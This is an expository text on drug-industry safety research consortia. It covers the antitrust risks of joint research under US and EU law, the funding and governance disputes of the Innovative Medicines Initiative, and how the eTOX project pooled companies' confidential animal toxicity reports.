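A project's scope can widen gradually without anyone breaking a rule on a particular day. Members can see the change by comparing this year's papers with the original project plan. They start requesting more data than the stated question needs, and compounds once identified by code numbers are now named. The end date moves for a second or third time, publication slips while members keep using the results, and the companies start sending project managers instead of toxicologists. A delay or a change of staff can be innocent, but several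 of these signs together are reason to stop and ask whether the group is still doing the project it agreed to. Sanofi requires its employees to repeat the full compliance check whenever an existing group starts a new project, but this catches gradual widening only if somebody admits that the project is new.

Suppose the kidney group compares how a marker behaves in rats, then publishes a recommended level above which a company should investigate further. Both steps are ordinary safety science. Next, the members promise each other to stop developing any drug that exceeds that level, and they exchange the names of their drugs to check that everyone is keeping the promise. The members are now making product decisions together, even though each step followed naturally from the last and was meant to protect patients.

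The rules would bar members from promising one another to respect a limit. Sanofi insists that a group's recommendations stay optional, HESI forbids coercion, and Contreras and Vertinsky want each company to keep control over which products it develops. If the members believe that every company should respect the limit, they can publish their evidence and ask the regulator to impose it. A limit imposed by the regulator would also bind companies that never joined the consortium.

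## Satisfying antitrust law

Calling joint work "precompetitive" does not protect it from an American antitrust suit. Contreras and Vertinsky found no US statute, regulation, official guideline, settlement or court decision that recognised or tried to define the category. Drug companies and health agencies have still tended to treat it as a legal safe harbour. When the Accelerating Medicines Partnership started in 2014, NIH said it should raise no antitrust concerns because the research was early and "pre-competitive" and everyone could use the results.

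Publishing the results gives a consortium a sound legal argument, but the label does not strengthen it. Drug consortia have relied on a general rule that lets companies do research together if the benefits outweigh the harm to competition. A few have also notified the government of their plans or asked for its opinion.

### How courts judge joint research

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between companies, forbids any contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts read it to forbid only agreements that restrict competition unreasonably. Companies that independently make the same decision do not violate section 1, because it applies only to agreements.

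Some agreements are illegal per se, which means that courts condemn them without studying their effects. The traditional examples are agreements to fix prices, cut output, divide up markets or boycott a competitor. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. For an agreement to be illegal under this rule, the companies must also have market power, meaning a position strong enough to distort competition. Courts almost always apply the rule of reason to genuine joint research. But if the members of a kidney safety project also agreed on prices for their drugs, the price agreement would be illegal however good their research was.

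Joint research can leave fewer independent attempts at the same problem, because companies that combine their programmes usually drop some of the approaches they would have tried separately. This saves money if those approaches were hopeless, but one of them might have been the best. The danger is greater if the members already sell a product that the research could make obsolete, or if regulatory approval makes it hard for a latecomer to catch up. Both conditions are common in the drug industry. A shared safety test is less worrying, because ten companies that validate one kidney marker together can still develop as many drugs as before.

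The research may also require companies to exchange information. The two federal antitrust agencies, the Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), accept that partners need to share technical knowledge. They object when partners also share prices, marketing strategies or product plans. This objection is the main legal reason for the meeting rules in the previous section.

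A consortium can turn companies away for ordinary reasons, such as a lack of relevant skills or a refusal to contribute. It runs into antitrust problems when its members dominate a field and exclude smaller rivals from both the work and the results. A consortium that advertises open membership and then expels a member may be in a weaker legal position than one that was selective from the start.

This complicates the earlier remedy for free-riding. Companies have a strong reason to join a consortium that owns its test and refuses to license it to outsiders, but the outsiders then have a reason to sue. Contreras and Vertinsky suggest licensing important results widely, much as the owners of patents on technical standards promise fair and non-discriminatory terms. Suppose nine firms pay for the test that costs 20, and a tenth later buys a licence for 2. The fee reduces the nine firms' total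 cost to 18, or 2 each, so all ten firms pay the same amount and gain 3. The tenth firm can wait to see whether the test works before paying, so the members could reasonably charge it a little more.

If the agreement seems likely to harm competition, the members have to show offsetting benefits. They might show that they are sharing the cost of research none would do alone, or combining skills that no single company has. The benefits should reach customers as better, cheaper or earlier products, so saving the members money is not enough. Contreras and Vertinsky complain that drug collaborations often claim to be efficient without comparing the gains with what competition would have produced.

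### Competition before there is a product

Drug companies compete first to develop medicines and then to sell them. US agencies call the first kind of competition an R&D market, which consists of the research aimed at a particular new product and any research that could substitute for it. Companies can therefore harm competition years before they have anything to sell.

The FTC acted on this idea in 1996, when the Swiss drug companies Ciba-Geigy and Sandoz planned to merge to form Novartis. Both held US patents critical to gene therapy and were competing to develop it. The FDA had not approved any gene therapy products, so there were no sales or market shares to add up. The FTC still feared that the merged company would refuse to license its patents, which would hold back other companies' research and leave patients with fewer treatments later. To settle the case, the companies agreed to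 license the patents to Rhône-Poulenc, one of their main competitors.

Gene therapy was still precompetitive in 1996 by the industry's usual definitions, but the FTC intervened anyway. The case is an imperfect guide to how the agencies would treat a consortium, because a merger ends all competition between two companies. Most disputes over R&D markets have involved mergers, and Contreras and Vertinsky report that even regulators disagree about how far antitrust law should police research. The agencies can treat a consortium like a merger if its members commit themselves for more than ten years, so the time limits in the previous section matter.

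### Why the smaller group can be in more trouble

Contreras and Vertinsky apply these principles to a hypothetical agreement on Parkinson's disease and to the lung cancer agreement from the previous section. Neither disease has an effective drug on the market.

| | Parkinson's group | Lung cancer group |
|---|---|---|
| **Members** | Six drug companies | Three biotechnology firms |
| **Share of research spending** | Over 90% of private US spending | 75% of industry spending |
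| **Joint work** | New studies and trials to find markers of the disease's progress | Sharing old data on failed drugs, and joint studies to narrow down the approaches |
| **Results** | Free to the public | Members only |
| **Management** | A separate organisation | No separate organisation |
| **Length** | Ten years | Not stated |

Contreras and Vertinsky see a significant risk to competition in the Parkinson's group because it includes nearly everyone who pays for the research. Each member had been looking for its own markers and will probably do less of that now. New companies could take up the search, but not if the members hold patents that block them. But the group will also run trials that produce new knowledge, and a company outside the group can use the published markers to test its own drug. The members also continue to develop separate drugs. Contreras and Vertinsky think these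 benefits may be enough to outweigh the risk, but don't guarantee it, and they advise the group to consider licensing any blocking patents.

The lung cancer group controls less of its field than the Parkinson's group, and two independent rivals remain. It still looks worse under antitrust law because its members set out to try fewer approaches, whereas the Parkinson's group loses separate research only as a side effect of producing something new. Suppose each of the three lung cancer firms is pursuing two treatments, and after comparing their old data they keep only two of the six. Patients lose nothing if the other four could never have worked. But if one of those four was the only treatment that would have worked, patients now depend on the two excluded firms to find it. Those firms have the least money, and because they can't see the members' data, they may repeat failures the members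 already know about.

The benefits are weaker too, because they consist largely of savings for the members. Contreras and Vertinsky ask whether the firms could achieve the same efficiency with fewer restrictions, and these firms probably could. Publishing the old trial data would prevent just as much duplicated work and also help the two rivals. Because no separate organisation runs the project, little prevents the scientists from discussing their companies' current drug candidates.

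Later-stage work can also be easier to defend than early research. In another of the hypotheticals, two companies that sell flu drugs for adults form a joint venture to develop and sell one for children. A third company has the only approved children's drug and refuses to license its patents. The venture isn't precompetitive, but it would bring competition to a market that has none, and Contreras and Vertinsky expect the agencies not to challenge it.

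### Notices, letters and safety zones

American companies have had three ways to reduce the legal risk of working together. The first is a notice under what is now the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Congress passed the original law in 1984, amid worries about Japanese competition and complaints from companies that antitrust enforcement discouraged joint research. The law requires courts to apply the rule of reason to joint ventures that carry out experiments, tests or exchanges of research data. If the companies also send the attorney general and the FTC a public notice of their names and the scope of their work, anyone who sues them successfully can recover only actual damages and legal fees, instead of the usual three times the damages.

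Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a consortium that files a notice of its project is liable for actual damages instead of triple damages, which can make a lawsuit not worth bringing. Suppose a small firm claims that a consortium shut it out of a market and cost it $10 million. The firm has a one in ten chance of winning and must spend $2 million on the case, which it recovers only if it wins. With triple damages, its expected award is $3 million and its expected cost is $1.8 million, so it sues. If the consortium has filed a notice, the expected award falls to $1 million and the firm does not sue. But filing a notice does not mean that the government has approved the project or must agree that it is legal. The Act also does not protect exchanges of prices or agreements to divide markets unless the project reasonably requires them.

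Companies can get more specific reassurance from a business review letter. They describe their plan to the DOJ, which says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. Its answer depends on the facts the companies supply. The DOJ can later change its position, and its letter does not prevent the FTC from challenging the plan or a competitor from suing. The request and the reply also become public, which may deter companies that don't want to disclose their research.

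The third source of reassurance was the agencies' *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which they issued in 2000. These set out two "safety zones" in which the agencies would not normally challenge a collaboration:

- The collaboration and its members together had no more than 20% of each market they might affect.
- For competition in research, at least three independent organisations outside the collaboration had the ability and the incentive to do equivalent work.

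Neither zone covered agreements that were illegal per se. In 2008, the DOJ used the 20% zone to clear a plan for insurers to underwrite very large commercial policies together, according to its *Digest of Business Reviews, 2008-2015*. The likely members collected about 5% of the premiums in that market. Drug consortia rarely have such a small share. Contreras and Vertinsky expected the research zone to be of little use to such consortia, because a project often includes most of the companies able to do the work. The lung cancer group, with 75% of the spending and two outside rivals, would have fallen outside both zones.

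The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. According to the American Action Forum's *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*, they called the guidelines outdated and told companies to consult the statutes and court decisions instead. The agencies also objected that safety zones had no basis in the antitrust statutes. They offered no replacement at the time, but began asking for views on one in February 2026. FTC commissioner Melissa Holyoak warned that the withdrawal would leave businesses "grasping in the dark", according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments on DOJ/FTC Guidance on Business Collaborations*.

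The Center wants the safety zones restored. It argues that the main harm from losing them is invisible, because companies shrink or abandon projects before anyone hears of them. That is plausible but hard to measure. Large drug consortia probably lost less than small ventures, since few consortia would have qualified for a safety zone. But their lawyers can no longer cite current agency guidelines that describe most joint research agreements as good for competition.

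The agencies have also withdrawn their older guidelines for health care, which contained a useful standard for sharing figures on prices and costs. The Department of Justice (DOJ) lists its health care decisions in *Business Reviews*, which shows how the standard worked. In 1995 a group of cancer research institutions wanted to compare the costs of treating patients in clinical trials. The DOJ was satisfied because at least five institutions would contribute and the data would be more than three months old. In a later survey of fees, no participant could account for more than 25% of any statistic. These limits are stricter than the arithmetical minimum of three contributors, but a cautious consortium could still adopt them.

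### The European exemption

European law also starts with a ban. Article 101(1) of the EU's main treaty forbids agreements that restrict competition, and Article 101(3) exempts an agreement that meets all of these conditions:

- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
- The restrictions are indispensable to achieving it.
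- The agreement does not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

The Parkinson's group would have a reasonable case under these conditions. Its free publication helps it meet the second condition, and its members' separate drug programmes help it meet the fourth. The lung cancer group would struggle to meet the third, because its members can learn from their own failed trials without shutting out two rivals.

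The European Commission spares many research agreements this analysis through a block exemption. The current version took effect on 1 July 2023. Competitors generally qualify if their combined market share is no more than 25%, and they get a two-year grace period if their share later rises above the limit. Two firms with a combined 22% could therefore use the European exemption, although they would have been too big for the American 20% zone even before 2024. An agreement above the limit can still be legal, but the companies have to justify it under Article 101(3). Since 2004 they have had to judge this themselves, because the Commission no longer takes applications for individual exemptions.

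### Which drug projects the government reviewed

Contreras and Vertinsky name two drug consortia, the SNP Consortium and the International Serious Adverse Events Consortium, that filed notices under the 1984 law. These are the two that Contreras advised, so others may have filed too. The notices limited what members could lose in court, without any official deciding that the projects were lawful.

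A few drug-company projects went to the DOJ for an opinion. The earliest was the American Heart Association's Pharmaceutical Roundtable, through which companies funded research on heart disease and stroke. According to Pink Sheet, its seven founding companies, which included Ciba-Geigy and Sandoz, each promised $300,000 a year for five years. The DOJ cleared the plan in April 1989. Seven years later, the FTC intervened when Ciba-Geigy and Sandoz wanted to merge, which shows that the law gives rivals much more freedom to fund research together than to merge.

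In September 1997 the Roundtable asked the Department of Justice (DOJ) for a second opinion, because it wanted to raise each member's contribution to $1 million a year and choose more specific topics. It received a favourable answer almost six months later. The DOJ called the Roundtable "essentially a funding device" and noted that independent researchers would do the work and that the findings would remain public. The DOJ quoted Joel Klein, then head of its antitrust division, as saying that joint ventures in basic research "are not usually on balance anticompetitive". He was describing research whose results no company could keep for itself, so his reasoning is encouraging for a body like the SNP Consortium but less relevant to one whose members open their own archives.

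In 2008 the CEO Roundtable on Cancer and the National Cancer Institute wanted to publish model clauses for clinical trial contracts. The Department of Justice announced in *Justice Department Will Not Oppose CEO Roundtable on Cancer's Proposal* (2008) that the clauses could shorten negotiations and were unlikely to harm competition. Slides from the National Cancer Institute list the conditions that the clauses were only a starting point, that nobody could promise to use them, and that companies and clinics were not to discuss their negotiating strategies. The decision is relevant to consortia that simplify trials, but the project involved no joint research.

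The best-documented review concerned antibody treatments for COVID-19. On 15 July 2020 Eli Lilly, AbCellera, Amgen, AstraZeneca, Genentech and GSK asked the Department of Justice to let them share information about their factories, and it agreed eight days later (Department of Justice, 2020). Preparing a factory for a new antibody takes months, so companies usually don't start until a drug looks likely to succeed. Expected demand was also too large for any one company to meet. A low estimate was 25 million doses, while about 53 million doses of all antibody drugs were sold in the United States in 2019.

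The companies planned to exchange technical details of their factories, the sources of their raw materials and the capacity they had set aside for COVID-19. Competitors who know one another's capacity can restrict supply together and push up prices. The DOJ accepted the exchange because its purpose was to increase supply, and because each company would decide alone how much capacity to offer. The companies also promised not to share prices or production costs, and to end the exchange after the crisis. The clearance lasted one year.

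This letter is a good model for limiting an exchange of information but a poor precedent for joint research. The DOJ expected the companies to keep competing on new treatments because they were not doing research together. It also acknowledged that the emergency review was less thorough than usual. Some of the exchange had already begun, and the DOJ does not normally review conduct that is under way. The Department of Justice's *Spotlight on Response to COVID-19* describes another of its pandemic letters, sent to four plasma companies, about common quality standards for donated plasma.

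The DOJ's list of health care reviews, which runs to July 2020, consists mostly of doctors' groups and hospitals. It includes no letter to the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium, the Biomarkers Consortium, the Accelerating Medicines Partnership or TransCelerate. These bodies seem to have assessed their own compliance with antitrust law, with help from their lawyers. NIH's statement about the Accelerating Medicines Partnership was also a self-assessment, since NIH was a member and cannot enforce antitrust law.

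The FDA's support does not make a safety consortium immune from antitrust enforcement. When medical distributors worked with the government to supply protective equipment in 2020, the DOJ explained that private companies are immune if a federal agency both compels and supervises their collaboration. The FDA does not compel anyone to join a safety consortium. A consortium's best protection is therefore to produce something new, publish it, and keep the joint work separate from the members' own drugs, as the Parkinson's group does but the lung cancer group does not.

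## Paying for and governing the work: the Innovative Medicines Initiative

A lawful consortium still needs money and an agreement on who decides how to spend it. European drug companies and the European Commission settled both when they created the Innovative Medicines Initiative (IMI), and auditors, universities and campaigners have argued about the terms ever since. The Commission pays universities and small firms in cash. Large drug companies, represented in the partnership by their trade federation, EFPIA, match that money by doing part of the research at their own expense.

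### Two halves of the bill

The EU set up IMI in December 2007. Under the European Commission's (2007) plan, €1 billion came from the EU's research budget and €1 billion from EFPIA and its member companies. A larger successor, IMI2, followed in 2014, and the Innovative Health Initiative (IHI) replaced it in November 2021. Four more trade associations, representing makers of vaccines, biotechnology, medical devices and imaging equipment, joined EFPIA for IHI.

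The European Court of Auditors' *Annual report on EU joint undertakings for the 2024 financial year* (2025) gives the amounts that each side promised and had delivered by the end of 2024:

| € million | IMI | IMI2 | IHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calls for projects** | 2008–2013 | 2014–2020 | From 2022 |
| **Promised by each side** | 1,000 | 1,638 | 1,200 |
| **Delivered by the EU** | 938.4 | 1,211.7 | 167.0 |
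| **Delivered by industry and its partners** | 858.6 | 1,428.1 | 63.0 |
| **Cash within the industry figure** | 21.9 | 41.1 | 4.1 |

Industry contributes almost all of its share as work. In the first two programmes, companies and their partners provided less than 3% of their share in cash, slightly less than they owed towards running the office.

The first programme finished in 2024, while IMI2 still had projects to pay for at the end of that year. IHI started slowly, and told the auditors that new rules and a different style of call had led to fewer good proposals in 2022. Science|Business reported that IHI planned to offer up to €163.1 million in a call in January 2026. The draft topics for the following summer included an AI model of toxicology that might let companies skip tests in a second animal species, according to Euresearch's *IHI Call 13*. IHI has since published draft topics for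 two more calls, and its legal mandate runs to the end of 2031.

### The budget of one project

Lanckmans (2023), in *IHI Call 5 project proposals*, divides participants into those who ask for public funding and those who contribute work or cash instead. Universities, small firms, non-profits and patient groups belong to the first group. In IHI's single-stage calls, industry members and their partners must cover at least 45% of a project's eligible costs, according to Čechmanová (2026). (IHI put the figure at half when it announced its twelfth call.)

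Suppose four drug companies, three universities, a small maker of laboratory tests and a patient group want to study kidney injury together. The work costs €20 million:

| Participant | Cost of its work | Public cash | Industry contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four drug companies | €8.5m | None | €8.5m in kind |
| Three universities | €7.5m | €7.0m | €0.5m in cash from one of the companies |
| Test maker | €3.0m | €3.0m | None |
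| Patient group | €1.0m | €1.0m | None |
| **Total** | **€20.0m** | **€11.0m** | **€9.0m (45%)** |

The companies contribute the €8.5 million in kind. The figure is their own estimate of what they spend on their toxicologists, animal studies and stored samples. On average, each company contributes €2.25 million and sees the results of a €20 million project.

Public money on this scale does much to solve the free-rider problem. If the public paid 11 of the 20 in the earlier example, two firms would be enough to carry on with the test. But five or more firms could have paid for the whole test themselves, in which case the public has bought something that industry might have bought anyway.

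The 45% rule also gives the companies a good deal of power over the other partners. If one company withdraws €2 million of work, the remaining €7 million can support a project of only about €15.6 million. The public share must then fall from €11 million to about €8.6 million, so the universities, the test maker and the patient group together lose €2.4 million through a decision they had no part in.

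### Who chose the topics

Five Commission officials and five EFPIA representatives sat on IMI's governing board, and the two sides took turns chairing it. Decisions needed 75% of the votes, so either side could block the other. These details come from *More private than public* (2020), a critical study by Global Health Advocates and Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying.

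Much of the influence was held below board level. EFPIA drafted the long-term research agenda in cooperation with the Commission, and seven Strategic Governing Groups turned it into topics for calls for proposals. In these groups, company staff outnumbered the Commission's officials or the independent scientists, in some cases by 20 to one.

A typical topic described the problem, named the companies that had signed up and listed what they would contribute. Universities and small firms then formed teams and competed to join them. Independent experts ranked the teams' short proposals, and the winning team wrote a full proposal with the companies, which experts also reviewed. The companies did not have to compete for their places, and the League of European Research Universities (LERU, 2010) complained that nobody evaluated the companies' expertise when teams applied.

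IMI2 also had a Scientific Committee and a group of government representatives to advise the board. The official interim evaluation of IMI2, quoted by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, found that neither had a significant influence. One committee member told the group that the board had no duty to answer the committee's papers, and that a project useful to society would not happen unless a company agreed to match the public money.

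### Public money and company priorities

Corporate Europe Observatory compared IMI's projects with 25 research priorities that the World Health Organization listed in 2013. It found nothing on hearing loss, newborn babies or bleeding after childbirth, and only one project connected to malaria, an app for reporting side effects. These gaps are a fair criticism because the EU had justified IMI partly as a remedy for market failures, although a fund for shared research tools would not necessarily cover every neglected illness. The method was also crude, because the group searched project descriptions for keywords. Its search for "ischaemic heart disease" found no projects, although IMI listed three on cardiovascular disease.

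The interim evaluation is harder to dismiss because it was official. It called the choice of topics "not transparent and too much top-down industry driven". Companies defended their role to the evaluators by pointing out that they supplied half the project budgets.

In its defence, the Commission said that it held half of the board's votes and that nothing could pass without its agreement. That veto could stop companies from pushing through a harmful project, but it could not make anyone contribute to a valuable project that no company wanted. EFPIA called the campaigners' report biased and listed the results of more than 100 IMI projects, including 69 new drug targets. Those results may show that the money was productive, but they have little bearing on who should have chosen the topics.

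The campaigners also accused IMI of subsidising research that companies would have paid for themselves. They quote an early EFPIA statement that in some cases the projects "replicate work that individual companies would have had to do anyway". EFPIA meant this as an advantage, and one shared study can replace several private ones, but the companies could make that saving by pooling their own money. To justify a subsidy, EFPIA would need to show that the companies would not have done this without it, or that the public gained something extra.

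The campaigners feared that companies would use joint projects to lobby regulators for weaker standards, which is a further concern for safety research. EFPIA had named safety regulation as an obstacle to new medicines and complained that regulators were becoming more averse to risk. C-Path's closeness to the FDA created the same danger. An independent final review would also help guard against this.

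IHI has opened up the choice of topics but has not reduced industry's place on the board. According to IHI (2023), the Commission has four representatives on the board, and Science|Business reported that they would sit with the five industry associations. The campaigners had wanted public-interest groups on the board and industry's share cut to below half. IHI replaced the old Scientific Committee with a Science and Innovation Panel (SIP). The minutes of IHI's *11th Meeting of the SIP* (2025) show that the panel reviews both draft topics and ideas from outside researchers.

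Most IHI calls now have a single stage, in which companies and universities apply as one team. Until late 2024, IHI defined every topic in advance, according to BioRN (2024). It then announced a pilot call in which applicants could propose their own problem, as long as it fitted the general agenda. This gives the old drafting groups less control over topics, but a team still can't apply without companies willing to cover their share.

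### Pricing a toxicologist's time

Because in-kind work counts towards the match, someone has to assign it a monetary value. Suppose a company reports contributing 2,000 hours of a toxicologist's time at €120 an hour, or €240,000. If she spent only 1,500 hours on the project, the contribution was worth €180,000. The project has then received €60,000 less work than the public paid to match, although the company has not received the difference in cash.

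Each company hired an auditor of its choice, who certified to the IMI office what the company had contributed. When the office asked for the timesheets that would verify a certificate, companies often refused, saying that the timesheets would expose other, confidential projects. The evaluators of the first IMI doubted that disclosure would do much harm. IMI also let companies count the hours their staff spent in the groups that drafted the topics as part of their contribution. Drafting is real work, but companies were earning credit for influencing how public money was spent.

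The Court of Auditors gave IHI's 2024 accounts a clean opinion. IHI estimated that errors still affected 1.8% of its spending from Horizon 2020, the EU budget line that pays for IMI2. That percentage covers grants, so it doesn't settle doubts about the value of the companies' work. Grant recipients make mistakes with staff time too. The auditors found wrongly calculated hourly rates in one of the four payments they checked.

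The European hydrogen partnership shows the risk of defining contributions too loosely. By the end of 2024, its private members had contributed 312% of their target for the 2014–2020 programme, but about 88% of this was "additional activities", or related work outside the partnership's own projects. The European Court of Auditors considers such work riskier because it is not chosen competitively. At IHI, it can make up at most 40% of private in-kind contributions, and companies have so far contributed mainly to the joint projects.

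Before it created IHI, the EU considered a more drastic remedy, a draft law for its next research programme that would have required partners to pay mostly in cash. EFPIA argued against compulsory cash at a board meeting in June 2018, and the €4.1 million in the table suggests that it largely succeeded. The EU adopted a narrower reform. IMI2 counted everything companies spent on a project, while IHI counts only costs eligible under the grant rules.

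### Who owned the results and who could use them

IMI's rules distinguished "background", the knowledge and materials that participants brought to a project, from "foreground", the project's results. Whoever produced a result owned it unless the project agreement gave it to somebody else. The other participants and their affiliated companies had a right to use it for research, free of charge or on "fair and reasonable terms". Outside parties could also ask for access.

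"Research use" covered everything except direct exploitation, which roughly means selling the result itself. If a university invented a better kidney test during a project, a drug company could use it to screen its own drugs but would need a separate licence to sell the test. The same rule applied to background the project needed, such as software the university had written years earlier.

LERU objected that these rights had no time limit, whereas under ordinary EU grants partners had to request access within a year of the project's end. A university could therefore never promise a buyer exclusive rights. It also had to open its work to affiliates that the companies refused to list, and nobody checked whether "research" had turned into something more commercial. Universities responded by contributing as little background as possible. In a second letter, LERU (2013) added that no university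 can maintain a mouse strain or a database forever. It described a project in which every partner, including the companies, had agreed to a five-year limit on access to some software, but the IMI office removed the limit.

Universities also lost money on IMI projects. For every €1 million that a university spent directly on research, IMI paid 75% of that sum plus 20% for overheads:

€1 million × 0.75 × 1.20 = €900,000.

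An ordinary EU grant at the time added 60% for overheads and so paid €1.2 million. An IMI project left the university €100,000 short before paying for its buildings or administration.

Other associations had protested in July 2010. Manufacturing Chemist's *Researchers protest against innovative medicines initiative* lists the European University Association and several biotechnology federations among the signatories. In a statement reproduced in ScienceGuide's *Medicijninnovatie onder druk* (2010), they called participation in the first two calls "well below potential". LERU went further and predicted "mediocre science". That prediction seems to have been too pessimistic, since independent evaluators later praised the quality of the projects, according to a Commission summary on Parltrack.

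The first concessions were small. In December 2011 IMI began to pay full overheads to organisations that tracked their full costs, but most universities did not track them. IMI also published a guidance note that explained the ownership rules without changing them. IMI2 then came under Horizon 2020, the programme whose rules the universities had asked for, but it still had its own intellectual property rules in 2018, when EFPIA argued on the board against reforming them. Industry also continued to draft the model project agreements. EFPIA's lawyers had written the one that universities disliked in 2010, and IHI tells applicants that its private members prepared the current template.

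For a safety test, the companies have the better case on results, because a test is of little use as a common standard if the right to use it expires after a year. The universities' case is stronger on background, which they made before the project began and mostly without the companies' help. A consortium could grant permanent access to the results and end access to everything else a year or two after the project.

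### What a founder has to choose

A founder has to decide early whether members should pay in cash or in kind. Members can contribute in kind some things that a safety consortium needs but can't buy, such as the archived animal studies that companies gave to eTOX, an IMI project. Cash is easier to audit and can pay for people who don't work for any member. Pricing in-kind work causes trouble mainly when something else depends on the price, such as a public grant or extra votes. Otherwise, members can just agree on who will do what. If a grant depends on the total, they should agree on hourly rates beforehand and let one auditor, bound to secrecy, inspect everyone's timesheets.

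Members can pay a flat fee or a share of each project they join. Suppose ten companies must contribute €9 million for a study of a rare kidney injury that matters to only two of them. If companies pay by project, those two must pay €4.5 million each and may well drop the study. With a flat fee, all ten pay €0.9 million, but eight of them are paying for something they don't need, and they will want a say in choosing later projects. A modest cash fee for the office and a few common projects, with separate contributions for the rest, would limit both problems.

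Choosing topics is harder because the choice depends on the money. Companies pick problems that they know are real and are willing to work on, while independent scientists may pick more important ones and then find that no company will join. IHI's open calls let applicants try to reconcile these priorities, although its early single-stage calls also attracted fewer good proposals. A founder who wants some topics studied regardless of the companies' interest has to set aside funds that companies don't have to match. Those funds have to be cash rather than staff time, because a company that has lent a toxicologist for work on kidneys is unlikely to let her spend the time on hearing loss.

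## Pooling confidential data: eTOX and its successors

Reports of old animal studies are among the most useful things a drug company can contribute in kind, but companies are especially reluctant to let rivals read them. Thirteen drug companies put thousands of these reports into one database in eTOX, an IMI project that ran from January 2010 to December 2016. A successor, eTRANSAFE, added results from patients. In a third project, MELLODDY, ten companies trained prediction models together while each kept its data in-house.

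### Why the companies opened their archives

In 2008 a group of industry safety scientists realised that their employers together held the largest collection of unpublished, high-quality animal toxicity data. Most of it was on paper or in scanned files. *Inroads to Predict in Vivo Toxicology* (Briggs, Cases and colleagues, 2012) reports that none of the 13 companies could tell from its own records which kind of liver damage was most common in its rats. Few companies had digitised their archives, because the work was slow and expensive, and each archive covered only the chemicals that company had tested. The Innovative Medicines Initiative (IMI) chose a team of universities and small firms to work with the companies. The funding came to €18.7 million over seven years, according to *Value of shared preclinical safety studies* (Briggs, Barber and colleagues, 2014).

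Funding didn't remove companies' temptation to hold back data. Sarntivijai, Blomberg and colleagues (2022), in *eTRANSAFE*, call this the prisoner's dilemma of data sharing. A company's risk grows with the amount it shares, so each does best by sharing as little as possible. This is the free-rider problem again, but harder to spot, since a company can attend every meeting and still donate only its least interesting reports. Sanz, Pognan and colleagues, in *Legacy data sharing to improve drug safety assessment*, credit contracts, technical protection, a neutral host and growing trust with overcoming the companies' reluctance, and also mention a snowball effect. Each company had to submit a monthly worksheet tracking the progress of each of its reports, which probably helped because it made delays visible.

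### One report's route into the database

Suppose a company gave a compound to rats for four weeks, saw kidney damage and dropped the compound. Six years later, the report is still in the archive, and a toxicologist proposes contributing it to eTOX.

A company's lawyers must first approve the data it shares. Most members needed permission from their research heads and patent departments for each structure or report. Some worried most about revealing data on drugs already on sale, others about drugs in development. Even an abandoned compound can become valuable again if somebody tries it against another disease. Bayer saved time by arranging a general permission that covered many reports.

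Next, the company must enter the results into a standard form, either itself or through one of three contract firms that the consortium chose after a trial run. For each dose and sex, the form records how many animals had each injury, how severe it was, and the average blood and urine values. It also includes the untreated rats and the original toxicologist's judgement of whether the drug caused the injury. The company checks any contractor's work and uploads the file over a secure connection to Lhasa Limited, a British non-profit that acted as the project's honest broker. The company sends confidential information in a separate file, and Lhasa stores it in a separate database.

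Lhasa then checks the entry against common rules, including rules for drawing chemical structures. Without them, the same compound from two companies could look like two compounds.

The terms also need standardizing. One pathologist writes "chronic inflammation" where another writes "inflammation", and terms changed over the decades even within a single company. The typist copies the original wording, a curator later links it to a preferred term, and a second scientist has to confirm the link. Users see both the original wording and the preferred term. By the end of the project, the curators had reduced 105,000 expressions to 7,300. They listed organs and injuries separately, so a user can search for every injury to the liver or for dead tissue in any organ.

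### Who could see what

Each company decided how sensitive its data were. Cases, Briggs and colleagues (2014), in *The eTOX Data-Sharing Project to Advance in Silico Drug-Induced Toxicity Prediction*, describe these classes of shared data:

| Class | Who sees the toxicity findings | Who sees the chemical structure |
|---|---|---|
| **Public** | Anyone, on request | Anyone, on request |
| **Non-confidential shared** | All project members | All project members |
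| **Confidential shared** | All project members | The owner, Lhasa, and model builders who sign a secrecy agreement |

The owner of the rat study would probably choose the confidential class. Other members could then learn that some compound damaged rats' kidneys at a certain dose, but not what it was or which protein it acted on. All partners signed a promise not to try to reconstruct hidden structures. Companies could also keep data entirely in-house and use them only to check the project's models. (The 2014 account by Briggs and colleagues puts the confidential class out of other members' reach altogether, but it too allows a company to share a study's findings while hiding the compound.)

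Lhasa was well suited to be the broker because it had already managed shared data on manufacturing impurities and on the inactive ingredients of medicines, and it owned a searchable toxicology database that it could adapt. Sarntivijai and colleagues recommend a broker that is already known to at least some partners, has no conflict of interest and keeps data secure. They think a non-profit earns trust more easily. Donors keep ownership of their data throughout.

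A broker can't prevent every leak, because a company's searches also reveal which structures interest it. The consortium therefore designed the final system to run inside each company's own network, where nobody else could see the searches.

Scientists outside the project soon asked for access too. They had to tell Lhasa, and either a project partner or the executive committee, what data they wanted. A data access officer looked up the data's confidentiality class, a scientific review produced a recommendation, and the officer passed it to the company that owned the data, which made the final decision. If the company agreed, it either ran the search itself or handed over the data. This veto must have made companies more willing to contribute, but an outsider who needed records from eight companies needed eight approvals.

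### What seven years of work produced

The database grew slowly at first:

| Date | Studies in the database | Compounds |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2012 | 15 reports | Not stated |
| End of 2012 | 1,073 study records | 160 |
| August 2014 | 4,291 study records | 1,403 |
| December 2016 | 8,196 studies | 1,947 |

Two years into the project, members had selected 2,091 reports and sent 1,648 to contractors, who had finished 106. Briggs and colleagues expected most of the reports to be available by the end of 2012, but only half the companies had contributed anything by then. The companies originally estimated that they held 10,736 suitable reports on about 1,900 compounds. The finished database covered about as many compounds but fewer studies, so the companies seem to have left out some repeat studies rather than whole compounds.

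The members became more open about the structures of their compounds. In August 2014 members could not see the structures of 37% of the compounds, and by the end this had fallen to 25%. A company loses nothing by disclosing the structure of an approved drug, but fewer than 20% of the compounds were FDA-approved drugs. At least 55% of the compounds therefore had a disclosed structure without being approved in the United States, which is much more openness than the members had expected in 2012.

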